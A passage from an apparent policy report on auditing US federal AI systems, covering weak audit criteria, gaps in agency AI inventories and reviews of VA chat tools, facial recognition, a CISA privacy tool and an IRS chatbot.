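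A USDA system without an ATO broke a regulation, but a Defense system with no requirements matching the tenets is harder to classify, because the tenets are department-wide aims that do not tell a programme manager what to test. GAO could describe the gap, but neither of its two recommendations dealt with the four systems. One was to write a charter for the council that coordinates Responsible AI, which had not met from late 2024 until August 2025. The other was to address the Responsible AI office's staff shortage, which GAO could measure against a set number of positions. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that a 2023 memo had authorised ten positions and that only three were filled by February 2026.

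The two reviews differed in other ways too. A Senate report had asked GAO to look at how the department implemented and oversaw its guidance, so GAO might not have evaluated individual systems even if firm requirements had covered them. GAO also warned that its sample could not represent the whole department, which had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026.

The evidence was also weaker. The counts come from respondents' own answers to a survey in the summer of 2025, while the USDA inspectors could look for approvals in a database. Because the rules require USDA staff to file ATO documents there, a missing file is evidence of a breach. If nobody has to write anything down, auditors must either rely on what officials tell them or test the system themselves.

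### Findings without an AI rule

Auditors can still find failures when no AI rule applies. The law requires federal agencies to maintain internal controls, the procedures that give managers reasonable assurance of meeting their objectives. Under the Yellow Book, a missing control can itself be a finding. GAO distinguishes controls that an agency never designed properly, controls it designed but did not put into practice, and controls that do not work as intended. For the fraud model, examples could be a launch plan without a test, a planned test that nobody ran, and a test run by someone who did not understand the results.

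This may be the best general substitute for an AI rule, because no agency can claim that it doesn't need controls. But a design deficiency exists only if the missing control was necessary, and the agency may argue that it wasn't. For example, it might say that a caseworker reviews every flag and that managers considered this enough. The auditor would then have to show that caseworkers seldom overrule the model. If a rule requires a test, the auditor doesn't have to prove that the test was necessary.

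The Yellow Book also covers "abuse", which means conduct that a prudent person would not consider reasonable and necessary, even if it breaks no rule. An auditor could try to apply this definition to an official who launched an untested model. The examples in the standards are much simpler, such as creating unneeded overtime or sending staff on personal errands. GAO calls the determination subjective and does not require auditors to search for abuse.

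GAO has also written its own benchmark for AI, the 2021 AI Accountability Framework, which groups key practices under four principles: governance, data, performance and monitoring. GAO compared the Department of Homeland Security's use of AI for cybersecurity with selected practices from the framework, according to the audit summary reproduced in OrangeSlices AI's *Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity*. But the framework is a weak benchmark because agencies may choose whether to follow it. GAO tells the Department of Veterans Affairs and other agencies that they "can use" it. The AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also voluntary, and it lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. An auditor who relied on the NIST framework would still have to argue that 3 percent was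 too high for the fraud model.

A benchmark gets stronger when an agency adopts it. The Defense Department included the four principles of GAO's framework in its November 2023 AI strategy, and GAO marked an earlier recommendation about the department's strategy as implemented and closed it. Yet less than two years later, three of the ten survey respondents did not know whether their system's outputs would be continuously monitored, although monitoring is one of the four principles. Putting the principles in a strategy satisfied the auditors but did not guarantee that the department's components would apply them.

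Agencies sometimes cite the lack of a rule as their reason for not acting. GAO (2026) examined how agencies buy AI. OMB had said that agencies should share what they learned from AI purchases in a common repository. According to the summary reprinted by ThreatBeat, officials at four agencies, including Defense and Homeland Security, told GAO they were not prepared to do so because their own policies did not require them to collect the lessons. GAO could still report the omission and explain that the agencies were missing chances to learn about matters like testing requirements in contracts. But if officials treat a White House instruction as optional until their own agency makes it compulsory, they will probably find a voluntary framework even easier to ignore.

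General law has more force than a benchmark because it binds an agency whether or not a system uses AI. USDA's inspectors cited the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, which requires agencies to keep assessing the harm that could come from unauthorised access to their systems. The Act supports a finding about hacking but not one about a model's mistakes. Discrimination law might give the auditor a legal standard for some mistakes, for example if the fraud model wrongly stopped claims from one ethnic group three times as often as claims from others. But she would need error rates for each group, and M-25-21 no longer has a separate requirement to compare them. Even with those rates, lawyers could dispute whether the disparity broke the law.

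An agency can't easily dismiss a finding based on its own promises, but it can change the promises. In January 2026, during GAO's September 2024 to October 2026 audit of the Defense Department, the department issued a new AI strategy. As GAO describes it, the strategy calls for Responsible AI to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". An auditor who had planned to hold the department to its earlier idea of responsible use would have had to start again. If audits of promises became the main form of control, agencies would also have a reason to promise less.

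Rules from the White House can be withdrawn too. In January 2025, President Trump rescinded President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which contained more than 100 requirements for agencies. But an agency under audit cannot rescind an executive order itself.

Auditors can also treat the absence of a rule as the problem. In December 2023 GAO reported that there was no government-wide guidance on how agencies should acquire and use AI, and that without it agencies could not manage AI consistently. GAO had a criterion for this finding because Congress had already ordered OMB to write the guidance. The finding could lead to a rule, but GAO could not determine from it whether any particular system had failed in the meantime.

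Auditors can still judge a system by its measured results. Some results are bad enough to need no benchmark. If a diagnostic tool missed nine tumours in ten, no hospital could defend it by pointing out that the law set no minimum. In less extreme cases, auditors can compare a system with whatever it replaced, since past performance is an accepted criterion. This requires records of how the old process performed, and even then the answer may be ambiguous.

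A hypothetical agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its clerks used to catch 400 of these and wrongly stop 500 honest claims. The model that replaced them catches 800 and wrongly stops 1,500. An auditor can establish these figures and show that the model catches 400 more fraudulent claims but harms 1,000 more honest claimants. Whether that is a failure depends on how many wrongful stops the programme should tolerate. If nobody set a limit before launch, the agency can accept every figure and still reject a finding of failure, arguing that it bought the model to catch fraud and the model catches twice as much.

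## Do auditors know which AI systems exist?

An auditor can work out a fraud model's error rate only if she knows an agency runs the model. A complaint or a newspaper story may lead her to one system. But if audits are supposed to protect people from thousands of systems, auditors need a list to choose from.

Suppose an agency runs 100 AI systems and lists 80 of them. If an auditor picks ten at random from the list, each listed system has a one-in-eight chance of being audited and the other 20 have none. Even if nobody tested those 20, she may find that all ten systems she picked passed their tests and conclude that the agency is doing well. The threat of an audit also won't deter any official who can keep a system off the list, so the 20 percent detection rate in the earlier worked example would be far too high for that official.

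The closest thing federal auditors have to a list of existing AI systems is the agencies' AI use case inventories. The Agriculture Department's inspectors, for example, chose the systems they examined from the department's inventory. Agencies compile these inventories mainly by asking their offices what they use, so they can miss systems that offices don't report.

### From 1,200 uses to 3,611

GAO reviewed the inventories in December 2023. Twenty of the 23 civilian agencies it examined reported about 1,200 current and planned AI uses for fiscal 2022, of which about 200 were in use. The other three reported none. Only five of the 20 provided comprehensive information for every entry. The other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data, such as entries that did not state how far along a project was, and two had listed things they later decided were not AI.

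The lists have grown since then. OMB's combined public inventory had 710 entries for 2023 and 3,611 for 2025. Reports of the 2024 total differ because OMB kept adding late submissions. Two days after the December 2024 deadline, FedScoop's *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases* (2024) reported 1,757 uses from 37 agencies. By 23 January 2025, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) had 2,133 uses from 41 agencies.

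The number of uses that agencies had labelled rights-impacting or safety-impacting, the top risk categories at the time, rose from 227 to 351 over the same weeks. The increase of 124 matches the number reported by the Justice Department, which updated its inventory on 21 January, so the first count almost certainly did not include Justice.

The late entries also affect how well agencies appear to have complied. The CIO Council's *AI in Action* (2024) reported that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80 percent of rights- or safety-impacting uses as of 16 December 2024. If that count omitted the Justice Department, it left out more than a third of the rights- or safety-impacting uses that agencies eventually disclosed.

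The reported growth rate also depends on the starting figure. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) calculated a 105 percent increase from 1,757 use cases. CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026) started from 2,133, which makes the increase 69 percent, but still called the result "more than double".

Neither percentage measures how much more AI the government uses. Fifteen more agencies submitted lists for 2025 than for 2024, and only 1,818 of the 3,611 uses were deployed or in pilots, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). NASA went from 18 entries to 425, which accounts for more than a quarter of the increase, but it had already been one of the two agencies with the most AI uses in GAO's 2023 review. NASA probably changed what it counted,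 since it is unlikely to have abandoned most of its AI and then started again. The rules for counting do change. Tax officials told GAO that agencies had to list every regression model, however simple, in 2023 but not in 2024.

### Following a system from one year to the next

An auditor can't tell from totals what happened to a particular system. In *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) tried to follow individual systems through the 2023, 2024 and 2025 releases. A palimpsest is a manuscript that someone has scraped and written over, leaving traces of the older text.

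The 2024 file had no ID numbers, and 704 entries in the 2025 file had none. Agencies also renamed their systems. Das and colleagues first paired entries from the same agency whose titles matched exactly, or where one long title began with the other. A program then scored the remaining possible pairs for similarity, with the title counting for 72 percent of the score, the description for 20 percent and the name of the bureau for 8 percent. The program proposed the best set of one-to-one matches, and a researcher checked the plausible ones by hand. The researcher accepted "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90", which scored 0.51 out of 1, as the same system, but rejected a match between "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool", which scored 0.48.

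This process linked 1,332 entries between 2024 and 2025, but only 150 across all three years. About 800 entries from 2024 have no match in 2025, and the public files don't show whether agencies closed, renamed, merged or split those systems. An auditor could find out from agency records, but would have to check each system individually.

### Leaving the top category

The linked entries include 272 uses that agencies had labelled rights- or safety-impacting in 2024. M-25-21 later merged those labels into the single category of high-impact AI, which covers the same kinds of effects. Das and colleagues found that 44 of the 272 uses, about one in six, were outside the new category in 2025:

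| Label in 2025 | Number of uses | What the agency had to explain |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact | 228 | Its safeguards, if the system was deployed |
| Presumed high-impact, but found not to be | 16 | Why the use did not meet the definition |
| Not high-impact | 28 | Nothing |

An agency that moved an AI use straight to the bottom category did not have to explain why, and it no longer had to answer questions about impact assessments, monitoring or appeals for that use. Agencies gave no reason for 18 of the 28 uses they moved this way, including all of those at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

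Even where OMB required a reason, agencies often wrote little about the system. The whole 2025 inventory has 110 entries in the middle category. Agencies justified 109 of them but used only 69 different texts. The Justice Department used the same sentence, which repeated the definition, for all 32 of its entries. One of the 32 was LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial records-search service. Justice classified it as rights-impacting in 2024 and not high-impact in 2025, but described its outputs identically in both years.

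Some of these changes may be correct. Agencies may have been too cautious in 2024, and they also moved 13 uses in the other direction, from neither rights- nor safety-impacting to high-impact. But agencies do not apply the label consistently. PATTERN, a tool that estimates a prisoner's risk of reoffending, appears twice in the 2025 inventory. The Office of Justice Programs labelled it high-impact and the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not. The two offices may use the scores differently, but a reader can't tell from the entries.

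The 44 uses would be a good place for an auditor to start. But to find such changes routinely, auditors need to compare this year's list with last year's, which currently takes a research project.

### What the entries leave out

Agencies now fill in more of the form. Of the entries that had to state whether the agency or a contractor developed the system, about one in five left this blank in 2024, compared with under 3 percent in 2025. But the field for potential impacts was blank for 102 (44.9 percent) of the deployed high-impact uses.

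Veterans Affairs left 94 of those 102 blanks, and it filled in most of its missing answers after the April 2026 compliance deadline. An auditor could therefore learn more by visiting Veterans Affairs than by surveying the whole government. Counting blanks also understates the problem in other departments, because some answers contain no information. For a résumé-screening tool already in use, the Department of Homeland Security wrote that "potential impacts will be identified during AI Impact Assessment".

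Answers about security approval are especially unreliable. Both the 2024 and 2025 inventories asked whether a use had an authorization to operate (ATO), which most of the Agriculture Department's AI uses had lacked. In each year, fewer than half of the entries required to answer did so. At the Interior Department, the answers went from mostly yes to mostly no, and 52 uses linked across the two inventories changed from yes to no. An ATO can cover a larger system that contains the AI, so officials may have started to read the question differently. An auditor who wanted to repeat the Agriculture inspection at Interior would have to look for the approvals directly instead of relying on the inventory.

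OMB also removed some questions from the inventory, which had 10 columns in 2023, 62 in 2024 and 36 in 2025. In 2024, OMB asked whether a system could act without direct human involvement in a way that could significantly affect rights or safety, and more than 60 percent of the answers were no. It also asked about documentation, such as performance metrics, and only 17.2 percent of entries listed complete documentation as available. Neither question appears in the 2025 inventory.

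The question about human involvement would be particularly useful to auditors now, because they could check an agency's claim that a system's output is only one input to a human decision against its earlier answer. The 2025 form did add a question on whether the agency trains the people who operate high-impact systems, but agencies reported established training in only 18.1 percent of the entries that required an answer.

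Das and colleagues studied what agencies published, so a blank field does not prove that an agency never assessed the impact. Auditors can demand the assessment, but journalists and advocacy groups usually can't, which leaves them with little to work with. The published descriptions are typically one sentence long, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*.

### AI that agencies did not know to report

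GAO looked for missing systems at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, in an audit that ended in March 2026. The IRS's internal inventory listed 126 active AI uses in June 2025. GAO could see the whole list, but the IRS could withhold 65 of the uses from the public because they were sensitive or were exempt research projects.

Even the internal list was incomplete. It omitted several AI tools that the IRS's criminal investigators had for gathering information online to help build cases. OMB presumes several kinds of law-enforcement AI to be high-impact, so such omissions could hide some of the riskiest systems. The IRS also left out the AI, including biometric technology, that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities.

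GAO found several reasons for the omissions. Officials responsible for the missing tools knew that the IRS had rules for AI but did not realise that the rules covered tools supplied by contractors. The criminal investigators also worried about revealing sensitive information to people outside law enforcement. Officials said they had not known that ID.me was using AI. A penalty for hiding systems would not have prevented that omission, because the officials could not report a system they did not know about.

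The IRS added other systems to the list late. It began work in November 2022 on a tool to identify employees and other users who might threaten its systems, but did not add the tool to the inventory until June 2025. Another 43 uses had begun before the IRS first published an inventory in August 2022 but did not appear on the internal list until 2023 or later. An auditor sampling from the list in its early years would have missed these systems.

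A single entry can also hide several uses. The IRS developed one model to help select tax returns for audit in a research programme. Two other units later used it to choose audits based on the risk of noncompliance, but all three uses shared one entry. GAO wanted separate entries so that the IRS could weigh the risks of each use and decide whether it was high-impact. IRS officials disagreed because the uses had a similar goal.

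GAO found at least one quality problem in 62 entries. The IRS began reviewing individual entries in 2024 but suspended the reviews in early 2025 after losing staff. Officials said they would rather accept partial information than have people leave their AI unreported. This is probably the right priority for auditing, because an auditor can ask about an incomplete entry but wouldn't know to ask about a system that was never reported.

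### Four years without a list

The Small Business Administration, which helps small firms obtain loans and federal contracts, issued no public AI inventory for any year from 2021 to 2024, according to GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* (May 2026).

The agency adopted a machine-learning tool in 2021 to prevent fraud in its pandemic loan programmes, but officials said they had believed there was nothing to report for 2021 to 2023. They missed the tool because they had not asked about AI outside the office of the chief information officer. By 2024 the agency had an internal list of 21 AI uses and had promised on its website to publish an inventory by December, but it never did. Officials could not tell GAO why, because nobody had documented the decisions and the staff responsible had left.

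After years of not reporting a working AI system, the agency paused all its AI uses in March 2025 and published its first inventory a year later. The inventory listed seven uses, all with operational dates in 2025, but officials told GAO that these projects were still in early development and had no end users.

The tool that flagged loan applications was missing from every public inventory, so a business owner whose application it wrongly flagged could not have looked it up. GAO learned of the omission during its September 2024 to May 2026 review of how AI might be used in small-business contracting and research programmes. By then the agency had already discontinued the tool.

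### What agencies don't have to list

Some AI is missing from the public inventory because the rules allow it. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies have exemptions, and OMB also left other national security systems out of the 2024 inventory. It excluded most research and development too, unless the AI was already influencing decisions about individuals or the agency had approved it for operational use. Agencies can also withhold details of other uses. The Justice Department says in its *AI Inventory* (2025) that it withheld some sensitive law-enforcement information but tried to release partial entries rather than withhold whole ones.

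In its *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024), OMB told agencies to submit metrics on AI uses that they did not have to list individually. An auditor can use aggregate figures like these to see that a category is growing, but not to draw a sample of individual uses to examine.

The same problem now affects ordinary commercial tools. In 2024, OMB asked whether each listed use was one of 19 common commercial tasks, such as summarising a long report. In 2025 it moved these tasks to a separate file, where each agency stated whether it used commercial AI for each of 20 tasks. Das and colleagues found that 37 of the 45 agencies in the file named Microsoft Copilot. For this file, OMB did not ask what data staff put into the tools or who checked the output. Most such uses are probably harmless, but an official who uses an assistant to tidy up emails could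 also use it to summarise the evidence in someone's benefit appeal.

Inventories are also likely to miss AI that staff use without permission. Nobody has a reliable count of this use, but researchers have looked for signs of AI in government publications. For *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) ran more than 3,000 Chinese and US documents through a commercial detector of AI-written text. The detector flagged almost no text in documents from 2021. In documents from early 2026, it flagged an average of 10 percent of the text in *Military Review*, a US Army journal, and 8 percent in news items from the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA. The DARPA figure is uncertain because it comes from only 13 documents.

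Both publications belong to the Defense Department, which is exempt from the inventory, so a method like this can find AI use in agencies that the official lists do not cover. But it cannot show whether anyone had authorised the AI, and Atkinson and O'Bryan warn that detectors make mistakes and that writers can evade them. The method also finds only AI that leaves traces in published text, so it would miss a model that ranks benefit claims.

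### Audits need lists, and lists need audits

The inventory is itself an upfront requirement, because agencies must list planned uses as well as current ones. If the government abolished all upfront requirements, it would also abolish the list auditors use to choose which systems to audit.

Outside researchers can compile a list without any such rule, but they will probably miss a lot. A 2020 census cited by Das and colleagues found 157 AI uses at 64 of 142 federal agencies. Two years later, when agencies had to report their own uses, 20 of them listed about 1,200. The gap is large, though different definitions and growth in AI use may explain part of it.

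Auditors have better access than researchers and could search agencies' other records. The Department of Justice planned to check what its offices reported against records of purchases, privacy reviews and IT approvals. As of May 2025, IRS procurement officials had not searched existing contracts for AI, leaving thousands of contracting documents unexamined. They pointed out that a contract may describe the result the agency wants without mentioning AI. But an official who had tried keyword searches thought they were feasible, and the IRS already owned AI software that could search the full text of its contracts.

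An auditor could therefore make a partial list even if OMB stopped requiring inventories, but she would still depend on records that agencies keep because of other upfront rules on purchasing, privacy and security. Making the list would also be slow. GAO's audit of the IRS took almost two years, although it covered staffing and strategy as well as the inventory.

However, requiring agencies to keep an inventory has not been enough by itself. The Small Business Administration ignored the requirement for years, and the IRS did not notice some of its own AI. Audits exposed both failures and led to some corrections. After GAO raised ID.me in June 2025, the IRS began adding the missing uses to its inventory. Its criminal investigators planned to submit seven more, although they attributed this to clearer instructions from OMB.

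The after-the-fact audit that found the Small Business Administration's failure has also led to pressure in Congress for a stronger reporting requirement. A House bill, the *Small Business Administration Artificial Intelligence Adoption Reporting Act of 2026*, would require the agency to carry out GAO's recommendation to establish proper reporting procedures. The House has passed a separate bill, the *SBA Artificial Intelligence Utilization Act of 2026*, that would require the agency to report on its use of AI.

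Someone who wanted to replace most upfront requirements with audits could still keep the inventory requirement. An inventory costs far less than testing every system, and auditors would struggle without one. But if it only listed names, auditors could only choose systems at random. To choose the most dangerous ones, they need to know whom each system affects and how much officials rely on it. Agencies are supposed to work out much of this in their impact assessments, so if they stopped doing the assessments, they would have less to put in the inventory.

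GAO notes that the Advancing American AI Act requires inventories only through 2027. OMB's guidance has no end date, but the White House can withdraw it. Unless Congress extends the Act's requirement, auditors after 2027 will depend on the executive branch's willingness to keep listing the systems to be audited.

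## What have federal audits of AI in use caught, and how soon?

Auditors who know that a system exists may still learn very little about how well it works. Federal audits of AI have so far mostly reported missing processes, which for the fraud model could mean a launch without a test. Auditors could also measure the model's errors by rechecking a sample of claims and counting the honest ones it stopped, or document harm, such as a family's eviction after its payments ended. A missing process makes errors more likely and harder to notice, but it doesn't prove that the model made any. A pre-launch test is meant to measure errors, so an audit has to measure them too if it is to replace the test.

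### Chat tools in veterans' health care

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) lets its staff use two general-purpose chat tools, its own VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, with patients' health information. A clinician can paste in the transcript of a visit, ask for a draft note, and copy the result into the patient's record.

The department's inspector general opened a review of this practice on 14 October 2025. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) drew on policies, internal messages, meeting minutes and interviews with the officials in charge. It did not measure how often the tools made mistakes.

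The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) Office of Inspector General (OIG) published a warning on 15 January 2026, five months before its full report. VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that VA's health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. Two small teams were running the AI work together informally, and they had not coordinated with the department's National Center for Patient Safety when they introduced the tools for clinical use.

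VA could not say how many clinicians used the tools on patients, so the inspectors relied on indirect signs, such as an online forum about VA GPT that had 10,997 active users over 90 days. Staff also shared prompts, the instructions they give to a chat tool, in an app. Of the 135 prompts in the app, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summarising information. The prompts are good evidence that some staff used the tools for clinical work, but they don't show how many did or how often.

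VA had no good way to count mistakes either. The inspectors searched its system for reporting medical errors and near misses, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. But the form had no category for AI, so a safety manager might record what happened to the patient without mentioning that a chat tool had written part of the note. VA also could not identify which records staff had created with AI. The lack of reports is therefore almost no evidence that the tools were safe.

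To illustrate the danger, VA OIG cited an outside study of AI-written clinical documentation. The study found a 1.5 percent rate of hallucinations, which are false information presented as fact. The researchers classed 44 percent of these as major because they could have affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. The AI also left out 3.5 percent of the sentences with relevant clinical information. VA's tools could be better or worse, since results depend heavily on the prompt and nobody at VA centrally checked the prompts staff shared.

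VA had not designated either chat tool as high-impact, so M-25-21 did not require the minimum risk management practices for them. VA's AI leaders compared the tools to a search engine and said users were responsible for what they did with the results. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text that may go into a medical record.

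M-25-21 offered some support to both VA and the inspectors. One VA leader told the inspectors that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level", and VA OIG accepted that this was consistent with the memorandum's instruction to remove unnecessary bureaucracy. But the memorandum also requires safeguards proportionate to the expected risk. The inspectors said they were concerned about VA's reading and recommended that it consider extending its high-impact safeguards to the chat tools, though they did not say outright that VA had broken the rule.

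The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and other evidence. They checked its output against the originals and decided that their use was not high-impact, because AI was not the principal basis for their decisions. A doctor who carefully checks every AI-written note could make a similar argument, but VA had no way of knowing how many doctors checked that carefully.

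The January warning led to some changes within months. VA put a patient safety representative on an AI committee, and the patient safety centre planned to add an AI category to the reporting system. The larger changes will take longer. In May 2026, VA promised to write guidance on the clinical use of chat tools, with performance tests before deployment, impact assessments and continued monitoring. The target date is April 2027, 18 months after the review began. In July 2026, VA OIG's summary page for *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* still listed all three recommendations as open.

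Neither tool could search the web when the inspectors examined them, but VA had enabled web search in Copilot Chat by the time the final report came out. An audit describes a system as it was during fieldwork, and a vendor can change a chat tool much faster than an inspector general can publish a report.

### A note-taking tool with safeguards

VA did designate another AI tool, Ambient AI Scribe, as high-impact, so VA had to follow the minimum practices for it. The scribe, which VA was testing in a pilot, listens to a clinical visit and drafts a note for the medical record. Most of the clinical prompts that staff shared for the chat tools had a similar purpose.

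This is close to a natural comparison, because one department was using AI for similar work under the same memorandum, with safeguards for the scribe but not for the chat tools. VA OIG noted that the scribe's safeguards included a feedback loop and a way to detect patterns, both of which the chat tools lacked. An auditor could start with these to find out how often the scribe made mistakes.

However, the comparison can't show that the scribe was safer for patients. The inspectors did not compare error rates or injuries between the two kinds of tool, and their report describes the scribe's safeguards without testing whether they worked. The tools also differ in ways unrelated to the rules. The scribe has one job and a limited group of users, so it is much easier to test than a chat tool that any employee can use for almost anything. VA would probably have watched a clinical pilot more closely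 even if OMB had required nothing.

The inspectors also didn't estimate the drawbacks of the safeguards. VA leaders said they had prioritized rapid access to the chat tools over safeguards they considered impractical. If the tools save clinicians a lot of time, a long delay for testing could have hurt patients too.

The audit's success depended partly on the upfront requirement. M-25-21 applied to the whole department, but VA's classification of the chat tools kept them outside the safeguards. The after-the-fact review revealed that classification, and the inspectors could challenge it because the memorandum defined high-impact AI and VA had already applied the definition to the scribe.

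### Facial recognition by federal police

GAO has audited law enforcement's use of facial recognition more than once. GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) surveyed 42 federal agencies that employ law enforcement officers. Fourteen used the technology in criminal investigations, and all 14 used systems owned by someone outside the federal government, such as a state agency or a company. Only one of the 14 agencies knew which outside systems its employees were using.

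GAO asked each of the other 13 agencies to track this use and then assess the risks, including inaccurate matches and threats to privacy. The Postal Inspection Service began requiring its inspectors to log their searches in October 2021, four months after the report came out. Risk assessments took much longer. Customs and Border Protection supplied one in November 2024, and the FBI supplied its assessments in June 2025.

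By March 2026, agencies had carried out 17 of the 26 recommendations. GAO had closed four more because the agencies had stopped using outside systems and had no plans to use them again. Five were still open. Almost five years after the report, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the firearms bureau (ATF) had neither a tracking system nor a risk assessment. Both were waiting for the Justice Department, which had put its final policy on facial recognition on hold.

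GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) looked at seven law enforcement agencies in the Justice and Homeland Security departments. Between October 2019 and March 2022, the agencies used four services, some of which can search billions of photos for a match to a suspect's face. None of the agencies required training at first. Usable records from six of them showed that staff had run about 60,000 searches before any training requirement was in place.

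FBI officials told the bureau's own reviewers, including its AI Ethics Council, that certain staff had to take training before using one of the services. GAO found that the FBI only recommended the training, and that 10 of the 196 people who had used the service had completed facial recognition training. The reviewers could not have discovered this from what officials had told them, but GAO could check the training records.

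The FBI began requiring training in December 2023, three months after GAO's report. Customs and Border Protection let its two services expire at the end of September 2023 and told staff to stop using such services. Homeland Security's investigators set up a check in June 2024 to ensure that only trained staff could open an account. Three recommendations about privacy requirements were still open when GAO last updated their status, and the Justice Department gave no date for finishing its share.

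These corrections were useful, but they came after the 60,000 searches had been run. GAO's count measures how much the agencies used a risky tool without training, but not how often the tool or its users made mistakes, such as pointing to the wrong person.

### Policies and a success at Homeland Security

The Homeland Security inspector general released a broader audit of the department's AI governance on 30 January 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *Audit Flags DHS for Insufficient Governance of AI Use*. The department had appointed a chief AI officer and issued AI guidance. But Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025) reported that the department had never written a plan to carry out its 2020 AI strategy. The inspector general identified 20 areas for improvement, and the department accepted the findings.

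The most serious gaps were in the offices that are supposed to protect the public. The privacy office had no formal process for prioritizing reviews or ensuring they were finished, according to Biometric Update's *DHS's compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*. An internal check in 2024 had found several incomplete reviews, including some of generative AI tools. The civil rights office's framework for assessing AI risks was still a draft.

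Within months of accepting these findings, the department launched Mobile Fortify, a face-recognition app that immigration agents use on people they stop. A Wired investigation, excerpted in beSpacific's *ICE and CBP's Face-Recognition App Can't Actually Verify Who People Are*, reported that the app was not designed to identify people reliably in the street. By one estimate, agents had used it more than 100,000 times. Wired also reported that the app was approved only after the department abandoned its own privacy rules. The audit had warned that privacy reviews were weak, but the inspector general had no power to delay the launch.

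GAO got much better results with a smaller Homeland Security system. The department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, uses an AI tool to detect personal data in reports about cyber threats, so that it doesn't share people's details unnecessarily. In February 2024, GAO compared the tool with 11 practices from its AI Accountability Framework. CISA fully followed four of them and partly followed five. It had not documented the sources of the data used to develop the tool or assessed whether that data was reliable.

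GAO made eight recommendations, seven about the tool and one about the department's inventory. The department carried out all eight between September 2024 and January 2025. CISA now tracks the rate of false detections and the time from detection to sharing, and analysts look at these figures every month. CISA also wrote procedures for testing the tool and correcting failures. GAO lists the new procedures among the benefits of its work in fiscal 2025.

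GAO's audit of the CISA tool is probably the best example so far of an audit improving a federal AI system. It succeeded without a binding AI rule because CISA agreed to follow a voluntary benchmark. But the conditions were favourable. GAO examined one tool in detail and gave its owner a list of specific tasks, mostly writing documents or setting up measurements, and none of the recommendations threatened the tool's future. GAO never established that the tool had been failing, so we can't tell how much personal data the changes have protected.

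### A tax chatbot that auditors tested

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), who audits the IRS, did measure errors. The IRS launched a chatbot in December 2021 for people who owe tax or have not filed a return. It is simple by current standards, because it gives preprogrammed answers and does not use generative AI.

TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) tested an IRS chatbot as a taxpayer would use it. In March 2025, auditors followed 206 paths through its menus and found responses that needed improvement on 29 of them (14 percent). Some responses contained broken links, and one offered a form without explaining how to complete it. The auditors also typed 53 terms into the search box. For 44 of these (83 percent), the chatbot either failed to recognise the term or gave an inadequate response. "Debit Card" returned the opening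 menu, and some terms returned computer code. The Spanish version had no search box.

The IRS could have found these problems years earlier. At the end of a session, the chatbot asked users whether the information had helped and told them that the IRS was collecting their answers to improve the service. But IRS officials told the auditors that they neither collected nor reviewed the answers. The IRS also had no performance measures for the chatbot, although an internal document had credited automated chatbots with reducing demand for phone calls.

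TIGTA told the IRS about the faulty responses in June 2025 and published its report a year later. The IRS agreed with all nine recommendations and said it had corrected the links and inadequate responses. It had also asked its vendor to add a search box in Spanish.

TIGTA took its criteria from a law on taxpayer service, general standards for internal control and OMB's rules on customer feedback. None was specifically about AI, but they were enough for auditing a chatbot, because nobody would argue that a broken link is acceptable. The auditors could also test the chatbot easily by typing in a question and seeing at once whether the answer was useful, without access to a model or to anyone's tax records.

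But the IRS could have run the same test before launch. The test would not have caught every fault, because web links can break later, so the IRS also needed to keep checking. M-25-21 makes both testing before launch and continued checking upfront requirements for high-impact AI, although a chatbot that answers general questions might well fall outside that category.

TIGTA learned less about the AI that helps the IRS decide whose tax returns to examine. Don't Mess With Taxes' *IRS watchdog says AI could make for more productive tax audits* (2025) reports that TIGTA found the existing selection models led to a high percentage of examinations that did not change the tax owed. Such examinations waste the IRS's time and burden people who filed correctly. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) recommended that the IRS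 use examination results to monitor and refine its AI.

The high no-change rate is a measured result, but it isn't clearly an AI error. The recommendation refers to deployed AI classification models and to selection models "if deployed", so older methods may have picked many of the unproductive cases. The clearer finding is that the IRS had no process for feeding the results back into its models. The IRS agreed with the recommendations, but TIGTA still listed them as open in January 2026.

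### How long each correction took

A dash in this table means that the published summaries give no date.

| System | In use | Audit began | Auditors reported | Fix made or promised | Kind of finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside facial recognition systems, 14 agencies | Between April 2018 and March 2020 | — | June 2021 | First tracking in October 2021; five of 26 recommendations open in March 2026 | Missing process |
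| Facial recognition services, seven agencies | Between October 2019 and March 2022 | — | September 2023 | FBI training rule in December 2023; three of ten recommendations still open | Missing process |
| CISA's personal-data detector | — | — | February 2024 | September 2024 to January 2025 | Missing process |
| Homeland Security's AI governance | Department-wide | — | January 2025 | Department agreed to improvements | Missing process |
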